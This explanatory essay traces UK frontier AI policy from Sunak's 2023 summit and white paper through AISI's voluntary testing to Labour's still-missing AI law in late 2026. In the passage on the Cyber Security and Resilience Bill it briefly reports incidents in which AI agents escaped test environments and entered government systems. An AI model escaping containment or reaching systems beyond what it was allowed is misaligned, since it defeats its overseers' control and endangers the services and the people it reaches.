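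Some of the people around Sunak were already worried about frontier risk. Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, was advising on the Taskforce by April and later helped prepare the summit. Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that month arguing that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down. Ministers appointed Hogarth after Sunak's change of tone, so his appointment looks more like a result of the turn than a cause of it. Clifford was in place early enough to have influenced it, but what he told Sunak in private is not public, so in his case too the only evidence is the order of events.

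Diplomacy explains why the government held a summit better than it explains why the government was worried about frontier risk. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* pointed out that Brexit had left Britain outside the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials coordinate policy. Hayward reported that British attempts to set up something similar with Washington had failed. A summit offered another way to join such discussions. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) also described hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but neither emerged from the summit at Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on the ethics of AI in 2018.

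Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, suspected that Sunak also wanted a legacy, with perhaps less than a year left in office and plenty of problems at home. But Gill took Sunak at his word that he believed AI mattered, particularly as the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

The letter and the government's turn may also share a cause. Ritchie and colleagues trace the British concern to ChatGPT, which made people doubt that regulating AI only where it was used would be enough, and the letter was a response to GPT-4. Even if the Future of Life Institute had never published it, Sunak would have seen what these models could do and heard from the people building them. Most likely, the developers' warnings and the chance to lead an international effort together persuaded him to focus on frontier risk, and the letter helped make the subject respectable. Nobody involved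 appears to have said that the letter changed government policy.

### Did talk of catastrophe suit the companies?

Critics gave a less flattering explanation, arguing that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination, and made the companies causing it look like the only people who could prevent something worse. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch later made a general version of this argument, complaining that schools of thought focused on the long-term future receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's technological ambitions.

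Critics in Britain could point to personal ties. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, reported that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company from which Clifford took a sabbatical to work for Sunak. Hassabis was at the May meeting, and Suleyman's new company, Inflection AI, joined the testing discussions at Bletchley. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) gave official advice on the paid post Sunak later took as a senior adviser to Anthropic. A job taken two years later is weak evidence of why he acted in 2023, but the investments were a real conflict of interest for a government relying on these people's advice.

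Air Street Press worried that big companies could use safety to keep out competitors. In July 2023 the leading labs formed the Frontier Model Forum to shape best practice and deal with governments. A company could join only if it had already deployed a frontier model and met the Forum's standard for commitment to safety. Air Street invests in smaller AI companies, so it had an interest of its own, but the worry was fair because the Forum set its own entry rules.

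But some of the most alarmed people had nothing to sell. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak, and Bengio was a university researcher. The summit was also broader than its critics had feared. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* reported that the programme left plenty of room for other discussions, and that participants agreed that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on present harms.

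The critics' account also does not easily explain why Sunak held back from regulation. His government had decided against new legislation before he met the chief executives in May, so they did not need to frighten him into that decision. Their warnings could just as easily have led him to regulate them, as some participants at Bletchley wanted. Still, the companies gave up little in 2023. They accepted outside testing on terms they could negotiate, and Sunak said publicly that he would not rush to bind them by law.

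## Did the turn change the law, and what became of the white paper?

Sunak's turn to frontier risk produced a summit and a testing institute, but no new law on the models themselves. Around the time of the summit, he said that binding requirements would probably be needed eventually. That went further than the white paper, in which officials had judged it premature to regulate foundation models. But he thought governments should first learn more about the risks, and he had not introduced an AI bill when he lost the July 2024 election. Ministers neither dropped the March 2023 plan nor replaced it with legislation, so they did not make a "U-turn" in either of those senses.

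### The February 2024 response

In February 2024 the UK government published its response to the white paper consultation. Ministers kept the main parts of the scheme. Existing regulators would go on applying the five principles in their own fields, and there would be no immediate bill. Ministers also put off the duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, because they wanted to see first what regulators did voluntarily.

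The government asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The Financial Conduct Authority responded by matching each of the white paper's five principles to rules it already enforced. The white paper was supposed to work this way, but the response also suggests that the principles added little for a regulator that already had strong powers.

The government offered regulators a total of £10 million to build up their technical skills. The House of Commons science committee later called this clearly insufficient. The government had also started to set up the central functions and was recruiting a team to monitor AI risks across the economy.

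The main addition was an argument for future binding rules on the few companies developing "highly capable general-purpose" AI, meaning foundation models that could do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the best models of the day. Ministers wanted these companies to be accountable for making their systems sufficiently safe, while existing regulators continued to deal with how people used them. A year earlier the same department had worried that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. This was the closest the Sunak government came to reversing its position in writing, but the change concerned what a later law should contain, and ministers gave no date for that law.

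The government wrote that it would legislate when it was "confident that it is the right thing to do". It would first need to believe that voluntary measures were not enough, that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and that a law would not unduly dampen innovation or competition. The government set no measure of when it would understand the risks well enough, so it is hard to see what would have obliged it to act.

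Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that more delay could leave Britain powerless to prevent harm from AI, or even to react properly afterwards. Parliament can take a year or more to pass a bill, so a government that starts drafting only after companies stop cooperating will have no powers when it most needs them.

The government argued for waiting because if it acted before it understood the risks and the right remedies, Britain would lose some of the benefits of AI and find it harder to adapt to new dangers. The EU's revisions to its draft AI Act gave this argument some support. But the argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a power to demand information. If ministers had made companies report their largest training runs, an idea officials had floated in the white paper, the government would have learned more about the risks it wanted to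 understand.

### What AISI could and could not do

In the meantime ministers relied on AISI, which grew out of the Taskforce. Its staff test what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. They might check whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, or whether a user can trick it into helping with a biological weapon. By October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

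AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a company or to stop a release. It needs the companies to agree, and at first they were slow to do so. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not let AISI test new models before release, despite what Sunak had announced at Bletchley. Cooperation improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

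This access was still not secure two years later. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right to inspect models would not have needed the US government's help to get this access.

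A committee of MPs made the same point in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), in *Guardrails for growth*, praised AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator. Under a voluntary system, companies do not have to show AISI a model before release, tell it about incidents, or act if AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. Narayan could only ask for companies' cooperation when he told them, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

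### Labour's promise

Labour, led by Keir Starmer, won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. This was close to what the Conservatives had argued for in February, except that Labour did not make regulation depend on learning more first. The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme for a session of Parliament. It said it would seek to establish suitable legislation for these companies, but did not list an AI bill.

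In November 2024 Peter Kyle, who had taken over Donelan's job, said that a law within the next year would make the labs' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. By February 2025, according to the Guardian, the government had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would not be ready until the next parliamentary session. Adding copyright probably made a quick bill less likely, since musicians and authors were already fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work.

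Britain also stepped back from the diplomacy it had started. In February 2025, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Many commentators suspected that the government wanted to please Washington, which it denied. Its stated reason is at least consistent with its push at Bletchley for stronger language about catastrophic harm. The declaration was not legally binding, so signing it would not have changed British law either.

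Days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and the criminal use of AI, not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI had already worked mostly on such risks, so the new name changed its public image more than its research, and it gave the institute no legal powers.

In July 2025, a year after the election, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote that British regulators governed the use of AI and AISI studied the most advanced models, but nobody regulated how companies developed them. Labour had promised to close this gap but had not yet done so. The three proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would set broad outcomes that companies must achieve and let them work out how, so it could keep up with technology better than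 a detailed statute can. The proposal resembles the white paper, except that a regulator could enforce the principles.

### The position in late 2026

By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including no power to halt a release, no duty to report incidents and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. It also found too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally. A London laboratory that began training the largest model yet would be in much the same position as in April 2023, because it could refuse if AISI asked to see the model.

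Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It was a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer puts forward rather than the government, and few of these become law unless ministers support them. The bill would have created an AI Authority and written principles very like the white paper's five into law. The first version passed the Lords but fell when Sunak called the 2024 election, and the second did not become law either.

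The government bill that came closest to covering frontier AI was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers began to consider adding AI to the bill in the autumn, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems. In early September, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that they were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A month later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

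Ministers tabled an AI amendment to the bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a modest step that would help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the amendment much more broadly. She argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions.

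The two accounts are compatible, because a clause can give ministers wide powers they have yet to use. But even on Smith's reading, the government could reach a developer only through an essential service that used its model. This is still regulation by use, as in the white paper, although it would have far more force. The bill was not yet law at the end of November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised that the government would pass it and table a further amendment.

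The duty to have due regard appears never to have become law. The Conservatives put it off, Labour's promise was about developers rather than regulators, and no act seems to have created it since. The status of the five principles is less clear. No minister appears to have withdrawn them, but they hardly feature in the government's AI announcements in late 2026, which are mostly about security.

The structure underneath them has lasted better. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government's reply on 20 November, which Donelan could have given in 2023, stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

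### Why there was still no bill

Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He already had an AI taskforce led by Lord Vallance, whose review had helped to shape the white paper. But when MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham said that countries should agree on common principles first. He hoped the G20 would do so in November 2027, in a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. Business Quarter found no timetable for a British law.

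Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter a week later. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reported that he opposed legally requiring independent tests before models are released, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced ones. On the same BBC programme, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter and an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training.

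Ministers had changed their reason for not legislating. In 2024 they thought they knew too little about the risks. By 2026 Burnham was describing the risks as urgent, and Reynolds was concerned that companies would respond to a law by keeping their models out of Britain. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Protecting that access had become an argument against a law, although Sunak had set up AISI partly so that any future law would rest on good evidence.

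The danger Reynolds described is real, but the available figures do not suggest that regulation makes a dramatic difference. Smith, who shares his worry, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, and the rate was only slightly higher in the EU, where regulation was much stricter. These averages could still hide harmful delays, for example if the delayed models were the best at finding security flaws.

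Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms would cover a chatbot on sale in London but would do little about a model that a company in California trains and uses internally for months before selling it. For that stage, Burnham is probably right that Britain needs other governments. Parliament can already regulate a company that trains its models in London.
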